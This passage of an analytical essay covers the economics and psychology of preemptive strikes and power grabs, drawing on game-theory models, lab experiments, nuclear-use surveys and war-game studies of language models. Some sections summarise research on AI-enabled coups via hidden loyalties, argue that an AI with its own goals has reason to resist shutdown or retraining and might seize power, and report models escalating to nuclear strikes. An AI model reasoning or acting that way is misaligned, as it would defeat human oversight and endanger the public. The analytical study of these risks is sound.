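A power grab may still shrink the economy that the winner takes over. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared growth under democracies, autocracies with working institutions, and personalist autocracies, in which one person or a small elite holds power. Across several datasets, wherever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in the personalist regimes. However, the ruler does not bear this whole loss. Someone who goes from receiving a fifth of an income of 100 to taking half of an income of 80 ends up with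 40 instead of 20.

### Those who come after

The stationary bandit needs a long reign, which winning one contest does not guarantee. *Odd, Enter; Even, Out* (Rasmusen 2017) models an incumbent leader and a known number of rivals who appear one at a time. A rival must pay a cost to enter the contest, everyone in a fight has an equal chance of winning, and losers cannot return. Whoever is leader when nobody else will enter takes the prize.

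Suppose the prize is worth 100 and entry costs 40. A lone rival enters, because an even chance of winning is worth 50, which leaves 10 after the cost of entry. With two rivals, neither enters. If the first beat the incumbent, the second would gain by challenging the winner, so the first has only a one-in-four chance of ending up with the prize and expects to lose 15. If both entered together, each would expect to lose about 7 in the three-way fight.

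With three rivals, the first enters, because the winner of the fight will face only two potential challengers, each afraid to attack because of the other. With four rivals, a winner would face three, one of whom would attack, so nobody enters. The pattern continues, with one entrant if the number of rivals is odd and none if it is even. The incumbent is therefore safer with two rivals than with one.

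The alternation between odd and even depends on everybody knowing how many rivals there are, and few plotters would know that. The underlying calculation works even without that knowledge. A rival that sees a chance z of having to defend the prize again expects a payoff of 10 − 25z from entering, so a 40 per cent chance of a later challenger is enough to keep it out.

Even a rival certain to defeat the present leader may hold back, because another rival could then attack the weakened winner. Suppose that each of two rivals would be sure to defeat the incumbent, but that the fight would leave the winner with only a 30 per cent chance of beating the other rival. If the prize is worth 100 and entry costs 60, either would gain 40 by attacking and then ruling undisturbed. But once one had attacked, the other could expect to gain 10 by challenging the winner, so the first to attack would expect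 to lose 30. If both entered before any fighting, each would have an even chance of the prize and would expect to lose 10. Both therefore stay out, and the incumbent survives despite being weaker than either. Rasmusen's examples come from democratic politics. Eugene McCarthy's challenge in 1968 helped to persuade President Johnson not to run again, and Michael Heseltine's in 1990 led to Margaret Thatcher's resignation, but both challengers then lost to candidates who entered after them.

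The old argument depends mainly on whether the weapon that removes current rivals will also stop later ones. If victory lets the winner prevent anyone else from acquiring such a weapon, z falls to zero and Rasmusen's reason for restraint disappears. If the winner's own officers or scientists could use the weapon next, winning may be worth little, even if the first victory is certain.

### If machines replace the helpers

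Technology could lower several of these costs at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without the cooperation that coups have always needed. According to *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, even dictators rely on others to keep power today, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. These people can refuse to obey, but their refusal would matter much less if AI systems did their work.

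The report is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It identifies three dangers: leaders of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Davidson and his co-authors think that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects, and that established democracies would not be immune.

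In Boix and Svolik's terms, such a workforce would raise the ruler's own share of power above κ, so she would no longer need allies. In Luo's model, it could push the physical limit on her power towards certainty, where power sharing fails. It could also weaken the stationary bandit's interest in his subjects. If machines produced most of the output, he would lose less by ruining people and gain less by building them roads.

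People would still have to build and install the systems, and those who foresaw the result could refuse, just as members of a junta refuse to join a purge that would make them the next targets. This protection works only if they know what they are building. A secret loyalty built into the systems would remove it, which makes it a different kind of danger from a leader openly demanding obedience. Exclusive access also matters, because a plotter whose opponents have equally good systems is no longer certain to win. To address these points, Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers make AI systems refuse to assist coups, search the systems for hidden loyalties, and give several parties access to powerful capabilities.

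A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* objects that the plotter would have to trust the AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to control them. Systems with goals of their own could then take power for themselves. The plotter would again face the problem of disloyal helpers, and these would be harder to watch. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one would go ahead, and the commenter concludes that attempted coups would make a takeover by AI more likely. The objection also no longer applies if developers learn to make AI systems reliably obedient. That would prevent takeovers by AI but make coups by people easier, unless the systems also refused unlawful orders.

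### Trade between humans and AI systems

If an AI system has goals of its own, it becomes a party to the conflict. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe the relation between humans and such systems as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Humans can switch off or retrain a system whose goals they dislike, and a capable system has reason to prevent this. Some illustrative payoffs, with the humans' listed first, are:

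| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking gives either side 4 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Mutual attack is therefore the only equilibrium.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue when others break them. Humans and AI systems could then trade, and whichever side attacked would lose its future gains from trade. They think a right not to be switched off would do less on its own, because humans would gain nothing by respecting it.

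If trade adds g to both sides' payoffs when they are at peace, peace becomes an equilibrium once g is greater than 1. With g = 2, a side that expects peace gets 5 by keeping it and 4 by attacking. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1 by attacking and 0 by waiting. Keeping the peace is the better choice only for a side that thinks the chance of the other keeping it is above 1/g, which is one half when g = 2 and one quarter when g = 4. Larger gains from trade therefore make peace less dependent on trust, but they do not guarantee it.

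The hardest case for the proposal is an AI system that is certain to win. If seizing everything were worth 20 to it instead of 4, trade would have to add more than 17 to keep it peaceful. Under comparative advantage, even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one, but that gain need not exceed what the stronger party could make from the weaker one's land and energy. The earlier table applies here too, since humans would be safe as partners only while their work was worth more than their resources would be without them.

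A court can make an AI system honour a contract only while the state behind the court is stronger than the system. Once the state is no longer stronger, the system needs its own reasons to honour contracts. One reason might be that it also relies on the courts in its dealings with other AI systems, and an attack on humans could destroy those courts. But AI systems might eventually be able to enforce agreements among themselves without human institutions.

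Property rights could also let AI systems accumulate the means to win a later conflict. Humans who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first, even though the rights were meant to discourage such attacks. The proposal is therefore most promising while neither side can be sure of winning and each still needs what the other produces.

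## Laboratory games in which people can disable each other

The models described so far predict behaviour from assumptions about what each side wants. Psychologists and economists have tested some of these predictions on people, usually students, who sit at separate computers and can spend a little of their own money to disable another player. Participants keep the money they have left at the end, so their choices have small but real consequences.

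### A button with no reply

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) introduced the simplest of these games in *Preemptive strike*. Two anonymous players each start with 1,500 yen and see a button on their screens. If neither presses it within a minute, both keep all their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer respond.

In one version, only one of the two players had a button, and one of the 26 people who had it pressed it. When both players had buttons, about half of 32 people pressed theirs.

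The one-sided version is the closest laboratory test of power that nobody can retaliate against, since the player is certain to succeed and stays anonymous. But pressing the button leaves that player with 1,400 yen instead of 1,500. The other player has nothing the first can take and will never get a button, so the game lacks both the rivalry and the later danger that the old argument relies on. The decision rule predicts restraint here too. The result does bear on Hobbes's remark that some people conquer for pleasure. Such people seem to be rare, at least when pressing the button costs them 100 yen.

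One in 26 is a rough estimate, because a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20 per cent. Even if the true rate were one in 26, the chance that at least one of 18 independent holders would strike would be more than even.

### When fear is a good reason to strike

The two versions differ only in whether the opponent has a button, which suggests that people strike because they fear being struck. That fear can be reasonable. Suppose a player thinks the other will press with probability q, and that each is equally likely to be faster if both press. Pressing is then worth 1,400 − 450q yen and holding back is worth 1,500 − 1,000q, so pressing pays if q is above 18 per cent. In general, if striking costs c and does harm H to the victim, it pays when

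q > 2c / (c + H).

Two later studies used different sums. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (2016), Mifune, Hizen and colleagues ran the game with 399 students, some playing alone and some in groups of three. In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), 176 students at Hokkaido University played for lower stakes and had less to lose from an attack. The table shows how often players struck in one-on-one games.

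| Version | Yen kept in peace | Yen kept after striking first | Yen kept after being struck | Striking pays if q is above | Share who struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, first study | 1,500 | 1,400 | 500 | 18% | 50% |
| 2013, second study | 1,500 | 1,400 | 500 | 18% | 30% |
| 2016 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 40% | 42% |
| 2017 | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 33% | 19% |

In her thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic calls holding back the choice that maximises a player's benefit and says that players have no reasonable expectation of being attacked. This is true if everybody reasons that way. But in both 2013 studies, strikes were so common that a player who knew the rate would have earned more by striking, while in 2017 such a player would have earned more by holding back. The game has one equilibrium in which everybody holds back and another in which everybody strikes, and players have to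 guess which is closer to how the others will act.

The 2017 researchers also asked players about their motives. Those who struck had worried more that the other player would press first, scoring 5.5 on a seven-point scale against 3.7 for the rest. Of the 176 players, 157 said they would be happier if both held back than if they struck successfully. Only half of the 34 who struck said this. Twelve were indifferent, and the remaining five were the only players in the study who said they would be happier with a successful strike. Fear is therefore a good explanation for many of the strikes, but some of the strikers did not much mind harming the other player. Thirty per cent of men struck, compared with 5 per cent of women. The difference between men and women was not statistically reliable in the 2013 studies.

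Giving players a way to protect themselves without harming the opponent separates these motives better than a questionnaire does. In *Does the Presence of Immigrants Increase Perceived Threat?*, Kashihara and Shimizu (2024) had 1,153 Japanese adults (average age 43) choose between attacking, defending and doing nothing. Each player started with 500 points and could spend 100 either to attack, which removed 400 of the opponent's points, or to defend, which blocked any attack. If both attacked, both ended with nothing. Attacking therefore never left a player with more points than defending did, and it left them with fewer when the opponent also attacked.

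About 13 per cent attacked anyway, although attacking protected nobody, and the rate was about the same whether they thought the opponent was Japanese or an immigrant. Between 42 and 48 per cent defended. Defending pays only if the chance of an attack is above 25 per cent, so many people paid for protection they did not need. The endowment was worth only 100 yen, less than a US dollar, so the attackers gave up very little. Some may also have misunderstood the rules.

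### Strangers, foreigners and groups

In two of the experiments, players were about as likely to strike a member of their own group as an outsider. In the 2017 experiment, the researchers divided students into groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then paired them with a member of their own group or the other one. In each case, 17 of 88 players struck. In the second 2013 study, strike rates were 29 per cent against members of a player's own group and 32 per cent against members of the other.

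Real nationalities had more effect. In *War or Peace*, Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017) had 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students play three times, once against someone from each country. American students could keep $14 if neither player struck or $12 if they struck first, and a victim lost everything. The stakes were similar in the other countries. Chinese students struck Japanese opponents 20 percentage points more often than Chinese ones, and American opponents 12 points more often. Japanese students struck Chinese opponents 25 points more often than Japanese ones, and American opponents 11 points more often. The American students struck all three nationalities about equally often.

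Expectations followed a similar pattern. Chinese students thought that 34 per cent of other Chinese would strike them, and that about 45 per cent of Japanese and Americans would. American students expected about half of every nationality to strike. With these payoffs, striking pays if the expected rate is above 18 to 25 per cent, depending on the country, so the average player in each country expected enough strikes to have a financial reason to strike. Players who expected more strikes also struck more.

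Jing and colleagues then offered the strikers a different button, which cost both players the same small amount and ruined nobody. In every country, more than half of the strikers who understood the new rules switched to it. This supports the earlier point about Hobbes that a threatened actor may need only to disarm its rival, not destroy it. But 15 per cent of all the Chinese students kept the harmful button against Japanese opponents, and 24 per cent of the Japanese students kept it against Chinese opponents. These students could have protected themselves at the same cost without ruining the other player. Restraint may be weaker between countries with a history of war than the single strike among 26 players suggests.

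Media coverage of a rival country also affected how often people struck its players. In a second experiment, 127 American adults watched one of two real television interviews about economic relations with China. The more favourable interview reduced strikes against Chinese players but not against Japanese ones. The less favourable one made viewers angrier about China's rise and increased their strikes against Chinese players.

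Mifune and colleagues expected people to strike more often when they faced a group, because groups seem more threatening than individuals. Each group of three had five minutes to discuss its decision in a soundproof room. The published test statistics imply these rates, with 50 decisions in each row:

| Who decides | Opponent | Strikes |
|---|---|---|
| One person | One person | 21 (42%) |
| One person | Three people | 17 (34%) |
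| Three people | Three people | 22 (44%) |
| Three people | One person | 36 (72%) |

Only groups facing a single person struck unusually often. Either side could disable the other completely by pressing first, so the groups did not have a stronger weapon. Mifune and colleagues suggest that the groups may have wrongly expected a lone opponent to panic and strike. They also note that a group had more to lose in total (1,200 yen, compared with the individual's 400), although each member's stake was the same as in the other conditions.

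Real groups also have leaders and ways to punish members. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song 2023) reports that in a group version of the game with neither, a threat from another group aroused intense fear and hope in players but did not change how often they attacked. In versions with punishment or a leader, threatened players tended to attack preemptively.

### A lead that may not last

These games last one minute, so players have no future rounds to protect. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) instead describes a first-strike game in which two players accumulate earnings over many rounds. In any round, either can disable the other, who then loses all past earnings, earns far less in later rounds and can no longer strike. Striking brings no money, so a player who cared only about money and believed the other did too would never strike.

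In some conditions, up to 80 per cent of players struck. Abbink and de Haan compared four treatments and concluded that players strongly feared others would be nasty, but were not nasty for its own sake themselves, and that mutual trust could greatly reduce hostility. The 80 per cent figure also reflects the length of the game. A player with a 10 per cent chance of striking in each round would have about a 79 per cent chance of striking at least once in fifteen rounds.

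Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons to this game. They put 228 students at Monash University into pairs for thirteen rounds. In each of the first twelve, a player chose a lottery that paid between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars, and could spend one dollar on a "rocket". In any round, a player could pay 1.50 dollars to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all past lottery winnings, kept only a tenth of later ones and could no longer strike. If the two had equal numbers, a strike disabled both. Players who struck with fewer rockets disabled only themselves. The instructions called the rockets tokens and did not mention war.

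There were four treatments:

| Treatment | Rule | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Both start with no rockets and see each other's stock | 13 of 29 (45%) | $7.22 |
| Hidden | As Base, but neither sees the other's stock | 3 of 29 (10%) | $7.60 |
| Asymmetry | As Base, but one player starts with half a rocket | 21 of 30 (70%) | $2.43 |
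| Trade | As Asymmetry, but the players can also share $7 in each round | 7 of 26 (27%) | $3.27 |

In the Base treatment, both players in 12 pairs bought a rocket every round, so neither ever had a lead. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point, and in 13 of those the leader struck, nine times immediately. The four peaceful pairs are hardly examples of restraint, because in two of them the lead appeared only in the last round, when the rival no longer had time to catch up, and in the other two the players became equal again.

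In the Hidden treatment, one player got ahead in 16 pairs, and none of those leaders struck. The only three strikes were in pairs with equal stocks, and each disabled both players. One of these strikes was a mistake. Leads were about as common as in the Base treatment, but the leaders did not know they were ahead. This is good evidence that doubt about success can restrain people who would otherwise strike, as the decision rule predicts. It also supports the earlier conclusion that a threatened state gains a great deal by hiding its weapons.

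The Asymmetry treatment is closest to the situation in the old argument. One player starts out certain to succeed if they strike, the victim cannot retaliate, and a rival who is not struck may later catch up. Nine of the 30 favoured players struck in the first round and eight more struck later. In another four pairs, the favoured player neither struck nor bought a rocket at the start, and the rival overtook them and struck. The first-round rate of 30 per cent is a fairer comparison with the one player in 26 than the rate over the whole game, and it is still far higher. The prospect of a dangerous rival probably explains much of the difference, though the two games also differ in other ways.

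The size of the lead also seems to matter. A rival can overturn a lead of half a rocket with a single purchase, and 15 of the 21 strikes took place when the lead was only that large. In seven of the nine peaceful pairs, one side built a lead of at least one and a half rockets. Leaders may have felt secure enough to wait, as the bargaining models predict when an advantage is not about to expire. But peaceful pairs also had more rounds in which to build a lead, so some of the large leads may have resulted from peace.

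Abbink and colleagues stress that nobody gains material resources by striking, but they acknowledge that a strike can save money if the rival would otherwise keep arming. A strike costs 1.50 dollars once, while a leader who expects to need two more rockets to stay ahead would spend two dollars. This small-scale version of the "costs of peace" could explain some strikes without fear or malice. Fear was still the reason players gave most often for arming. In the Base and Hidden treatments, 82 per cent of those who bought rockets said they wanted insurance against being disabled, and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to disable someone else. Three of the 13 strikes in the Base treatment look more like spite, because they came in the last round, when the victim could no longer become a threat.

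Trade reduced the strike rate from 70 to 27 per cent. In each round, the two players had a minute to agree on how to divide seven dollars, and a strike ended trading permanently. A favoured player who struck in the first round therefore gave up eleven later chances to trade. In the pairs that stayed peaceful, players nearly always reached agreement, usually on an equal split, and those with more rockets got at most a few cents more. This result is surprising given the bargaining models, in which a side certain to win can take almost everything by threat. Players may have thought that an unequal demand was unfair, or that a threat to destroy a profitable partner would not be believed.

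### Fighting for a prize

In all these games, a player who trusted the opponent would keep the most money by never striking. By contrast, fighting can be profitable in the preventive-war game described earlier, which Abbink and colleagues ran in 2022. The declining side in that game also need not fear an attack, because its rival cannot start a fight.

In the experiment, 470 students in Nanjing each played twenty rounds. The sides bargained over ten tokens in the first stage and ten more in the second. In the basic treatment, fighting cost each side five tokens, and the declining side's chance of winning fell from 80 per cent in the first stage to 30 per cent in the second. Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth an average of 11 tokens to the declining side, one more than the rising side could offer at that stage.

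| Treatment | Value of fighting at once | Predicted rate of fighting in the first stage | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 11 | 100% | 57% |
| Smaller power shift (from 70% to 30%) | 9 | 0% | 41% |
| Rising side can bind itself to its second offer | 11 | 0% | 44% |
| Players can exchange messages first | 11 | 100% | 29% |
| Same opponent in every round | 11 | 100% | 37% |
| Cost of fighting raised to 9 | 7 | 0% | 27% |
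| Cost of fighting lowered to 1 | 15 | 100% | 72% |

Smaller power shifts, binding promises and higher costs all reduced fighting, as the theory predicts, but the rates of fighting never came close to the predicted extremes. One reason is that the theory leaves out players' dislike of risk. A declining side that fought in the basic game had an 80 per cent chance of gaining 15 tokens and a 20 per cent chance of losing five. If the rising side offered all ten tokens, the declining side could accept them and take no risk. Fighting earned only one token more on average, worth about three US cents, so a fairly cautious person could easily decline to fight. Even so, 47 per cent of players fought after receiving that offer. When the cost fell to one token and fighting became clearly worthwhile, 65 per cent fought.

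Fairness explains some of the fighting that the theory does not predict. The total would be divided equally if the declining player received ten tokens in the first stage and none in the second. When fighting cost nine tokens, an offer of seven should in theory have prevented it, but declining players often fought if they received less than ten. Rising players learned to offer ten. Only 8 per cent of those offers led to a fight, and fighting almost stopped in the later rounds. A player's willingness to fight at a loss can therefore lead to better offers, which then make fighting rare.

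In the basic game, the rising side could announce what it planned to offer in the second stage but could not commit to it, and these announcements had no effect on whether the declining side fought. Declining players were right to be sceptical, since rising players who reached the second stage offered an average of only half a token. Making the promises binding helped less than it should have, because 42 per cent of offers were still too low to match the value of fighting. Declining players fought after 60 per cent of those low offers and 32 per cent of the adequate ones.

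Exchanging messages and dealing with each other repeatedly reduced fighting more than binding promises did, although in theory neither messages nor repetition should have had any effect. Players who could exchange messages often agreed on an equal division, either all ten tokens at once or five in each stage. The declining side rejected 66 per cent of first offers of five tokens in the basic game, but 31 per cent when players could exchange messages.

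Abbink and colleagues also describe several related experiments. Tingley (2011) found more preventive wars in a game where the future counted for more, which is consistent with Powell's argument about patient states. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013) found that side payments reduced conflict only if they were binding. Kimbrough and colleagues (2015) let players toss a coin instead of fighting for a prize. The coin toss sometimes reduced conflict, even though the loser could still fight, which is the obstacle Powell identified when two claimants want the same throne. In a 2014 experiment by Lacomba and others, however, the winner of a contest could take the loser's resources, and conflict could escalate when the contest was repeated.

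None of these games has three independent sides. Each group of three in the 2016 experiment acted as one player, so the results cannot show whether people would unite against the strongest rival or refuse to join a purge for fear of being next.

### From a few dollars to a war

The stakes were low in all of these experiments. Players took home about 31 Australian dollars on average in the arms-race game and about ten US dollars in the preventive-war game. Small stakes should increase striking, because a spiteful strike costs little, but they also give players less to fear or gain. The second effect may explain why players in the 2017 experiment struck less often when an attack would cost them half of their money than when it would cost two-thirds.

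Anonymity and neutral language probably made striking easier. Nobody could identify the player who pressed the button, and disabling a "token" holder does not look like killing anyone. A leader who orders a real first strike must face the deaths, the survivors and the judgement of other countries. Real leaders may also have reasons to strike that students lack, such as ensuring the survival of their government or of millions of citizens.

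Most participants were also university students in East Asia, Australia or the United States, where norms discourage open aggression. They decided quickly, and in the preemptive strike game nearly everyone who pressed the button did so within a second of the start. Governments usually have longer and can consult advisers. Abbink and colleagues suggest that this might bring leaders closer to the peaceful equilibrium of the arms-race game, but add that even slight doubt about the other side's rationality can lead rational players away from it.

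The experiments also do not test the central case in the old argument, in which a player is certain to succeed and has much to gain. The player with the only button was certain to succeed but gained nothing, while the declining side in the preventive-war game could gain a great deal but had at least a 20 per cent chance of losing. Making the declining side certain to win in the first stage would test this case, and risk could then not explain a refusal to fight.

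## Surveys, war games and simulated crises

Researchers can use surveys to ask people to imagine that their country is about to use a nuclear weapon, the central case that the experiments with money could not reproduce. War games and computer simulations add an opponent who reacts.

### American opinion on nuclear strikes

Many scholars partly attribute the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 to a "nuclear taboo", a term the political scientist Nina Tannenwald popularised. She defines it as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. Deterrence theory attributes this restraint to fear of retaliation. The difference matters for the old argument because an actor that is certain to win has no retaliation to fear. A genuine taboo would still restrain that actor, who would then resemble Bostrom's rule-followers, who refuse certain acts whatever the consequences.

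*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) looked for a taboo against using nuclear weapons with a survey experiment, which gave respondents different versions of a scenario to see which details changed their answers. It found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Support rose sharply when nuclear weapons were better than conventional ones at destroying critical targets. People who opposed a nuclear strike seemed to do so mainly because the precedent might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

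The fear of setting a precedent is part of the cost c in the decision rule, since even a successful strike would set one. But it matters only while other states have nuclear weapons or could get them. It might restrain a country that could destroy one rival among many, but an actor able to disarm everyone at once could ignore it.

A later scenario put many more lives at stake. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran in which the United States faced a choice like President Truman's in 1945. It could fight on the ground or use a nuclear weapon against Iranian civilians to end the war. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that 60 per cent of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty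 were more likely to approve.

Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, dates the survey to about 2015 and considers it bad news for anyone who expected the public to restrain a president. For comparison, 85 per cent of Americans told pollsters in August 1945 they approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though approval has since fallen.

### How many soldiers justify a strike

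*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a follow-up that varied the number of deaths on both sides. In September and October 2024, 2,957 American adults read that Iran had attacked the United States in response to economic sanctions. The United States would win the resulting ground war even without a nuclear strike, but would lose 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 more soldiers. A nuclear strike would end the war sooner and, in most versions, prevent all those losses, but it would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians.

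As the projected military losses rose, even people opposed to nuclear weapons became more willing to use them. The larger strike still had significant support when it would save only 100 soldiers and kill 20,000 civilians for each soldier saved. Support was lower in a version that mentioned political tension at home instead of military deaths. The researchers attribute much of this to "psychic numbing", in which people feel less and less for each additional victim, combined with a bias towards their own side.

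One comparison tested this explanation directly. If the distress people feel grows with the square root of the number of deaths, reducing 8,000 deaths to zero relieves about 89 units of distress, while reducing 20,000 deaths to 12,000 relieves only about 32, although both save 8,000 lives. Support for a strike was lower in the second case, as the researchers had predicted. If people feel the same way about danger from rivals, a strike that promises to remove the danger completely, as the one in the old argument does, will appeal to them more than one that removes only part of it.

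Later in the survey, all respondents could choose among the ground war, the strike that would kill 100,000 people and the strike that would kill 2 million. The researchers expected the larger strike to make the smaller one look acceptable, and they report that people appalled by a strike may come to support it as a "lesser evil". The clearest test is among respondents who had originally chosen between the ground war and the smaller strike. Those who had rejected the smaller strike had no good reason to switch to it, because the only new option was worse. Respondents who had first considered only the larger strike could switch to the smaller one without contradicting themselves, since it was new to them and killed far fewer people.

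The survey also asked eight questions about attitudes to punishment, on subjects such as the death penalty, belief in Hell and whether some people deserve to suffer. Respondents were more likely to support a nuclear strike with each punitive answer they gave. These attitudes closely followed party lines, with 68 per cent of Republicans but only 8 per cent of Democrats in the most punitive group, so their effect is hard to separate from that of politics. Either way, the results suggest that restraint depends a great deal on who controls the weapon.

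The figures come from a sample of Americans with equal numbers of men and women and of Republicans and Democrats. About 85 per cent of them had attended college. Each version of the scenario had only about 200 respondents, so a result near 50 per cent could be off by seven points in either direction.

### From a survey answer to a first strike

These surveys give the old argument some support, because they suggest that many people would not rule out a nuclear strike on principle. But in the 2024 scenario, Iran attacks first and American soldiers will die if the war continues, so the strike would not be preventive. Someone who approves of a strike to end a war or punish an aggressor might reject one against a peaceful country that could become dangerous in twenty years.

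Respondents to the 2024 survey also had to choose between the ground war and a nuclear strike. Unlike the sides in the bargaining models, they could not threaten the strike and offer terms. Some who chose the strike might have preferred a settlement.

Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, and nobody will blame them for the deaths. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that earlier surveys used fictitious scenarios without real political stakes or context. Before the 2016 presidential election, they ran an experiment using Donald Trump's real statements about nuclear weapons. This was more realistic in one respect, because the statements came from a candidate who might soon command the arsenal. But the experiment measures how people respond to a politician who challenges the norm, and their answers may reflect their opinion of Trump.

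Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, accept that survey research has produced impressive, though contested, evidence that norms have only a limited effect on public attitudes. But they argue that its theoretical weaknesses make it a poor guide to why states have not used nuclear weapons. For one thing, a norm can restrain a government without making an act unthinkable to every citizen. Officials might still refuse to launch a nuclear strike because they expect allies to object, or because their own institutions treat it as a last resort.

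Surveys abroad also find conditional support for nuclear use. In 2022 Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino reported that most people surveyed in the United States, Britain, France and Israel endorsed nuclear use when it was the most effective option, but support was weaker when many civilians would die. In *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (2024), Joshua Schwartz cites polls in which a majority or near-majority in those four countries and China supported their own government using nuclear weapons in certain circumstances.

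People may judge another country's strike more harshly than their own country's. In another article, Schwartz (2024) quotes a prediction that the American people would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, while a larger share of people abroad, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that it was just. For a government that depends on allies, the allies' reaction is part of c and could outweigh approval at home, but it would matter much less to an actor that no longer needed them.

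### War games with human players

The public does not decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, so researchers such as Pauly (2018) have turned to war games, in which players act as leaders and advisers in an invented crisis. Unlike a survey respondent, a player who wants to strike may have to persuade colleagues and then deal with the opponent's reply.

War games can show what reasons people give one another for striking or holding back, but it is harder to tell whether they would act on those reasons in a real crisis. Players know that nobody will die, which may make them more willing to experiment. Officials may also want to look responsible in front of colleagues, and so show more restraint than they would if they feared for their country. These effects push in opposite directions, and a single game cannot show which is stronger.

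The opponent also matters, because players who refuse to attack a country with nuclear weapons may simply fear retaliation. Only a game against an opponent that cannot retaliate can test whether something else would restrain them.

Some recent studies use war games to compare people with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that in 2024 Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario's framing greatly affected their choices. Also in 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts.

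### A tournament between language models

Payne's own study had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One power, State Alpha, had better technology and more warheads (1,944 against 347), while the other, State Beta, had a much larger army. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

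The models chose from thirty actions, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models received descriptions of the actions but not the numbers that Payne used to rank them. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a larger gap between the two actions meant a larger gain. A side won the game by taking a lead of five points.

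In 95 per cent of games, at least one side took an action that Payne ranks at or above a limited nuclear strike. That figure probably overstates how often a nuclear weapon was fired, because two of the actions ranked above a limited strike are only threats. In 76 per cent of games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further. The next table gives the results for each model, counting a game between two copies of the same model as two appearances.

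| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice by accident, because the simulation gave every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more severe than the model had chosen. In one case GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, and in the other a campaign of tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets.

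### The effect of a deadline

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a fixed end. Without a deadline, its most aggressive action in a typical game was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening cities. In one twelve-turn game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh turn and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won immediately.

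The decision rule can explain much of this change. A model that was behind near the deadline could expect to lose if it held back, so V was low. A strike on the final turn was also the closest the tournament came to an attack without retaliation, because the victim had no later turn in which to respond. The opponent could still strike on the same turn, since both sides moved simultaneously.

The deadline games also had more alarming scenarios. In one, both models were told that their opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that hesitation meant annihilation. This was the scenario in which Gemini deliberately chose nuclear war, by the fourth turn. In another, the model was told that defeat would mean the end of its government and that it had to consider all options despite the nuclear taboo. Payne acknowledges that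 he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

The number of games is also small. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2, chance would produce a split as uneven as 0 wins in 4 and 6 in 8 about 6 per cent of the time. The pattern is worth testing with more games, preferably by playing the same scenario with and without a deadline.

### Threats and concessions

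Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe a response, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike. He concludes that such actions usually provoked further escalation, and that the few successful threats came from models that had already shown they would carry them out.

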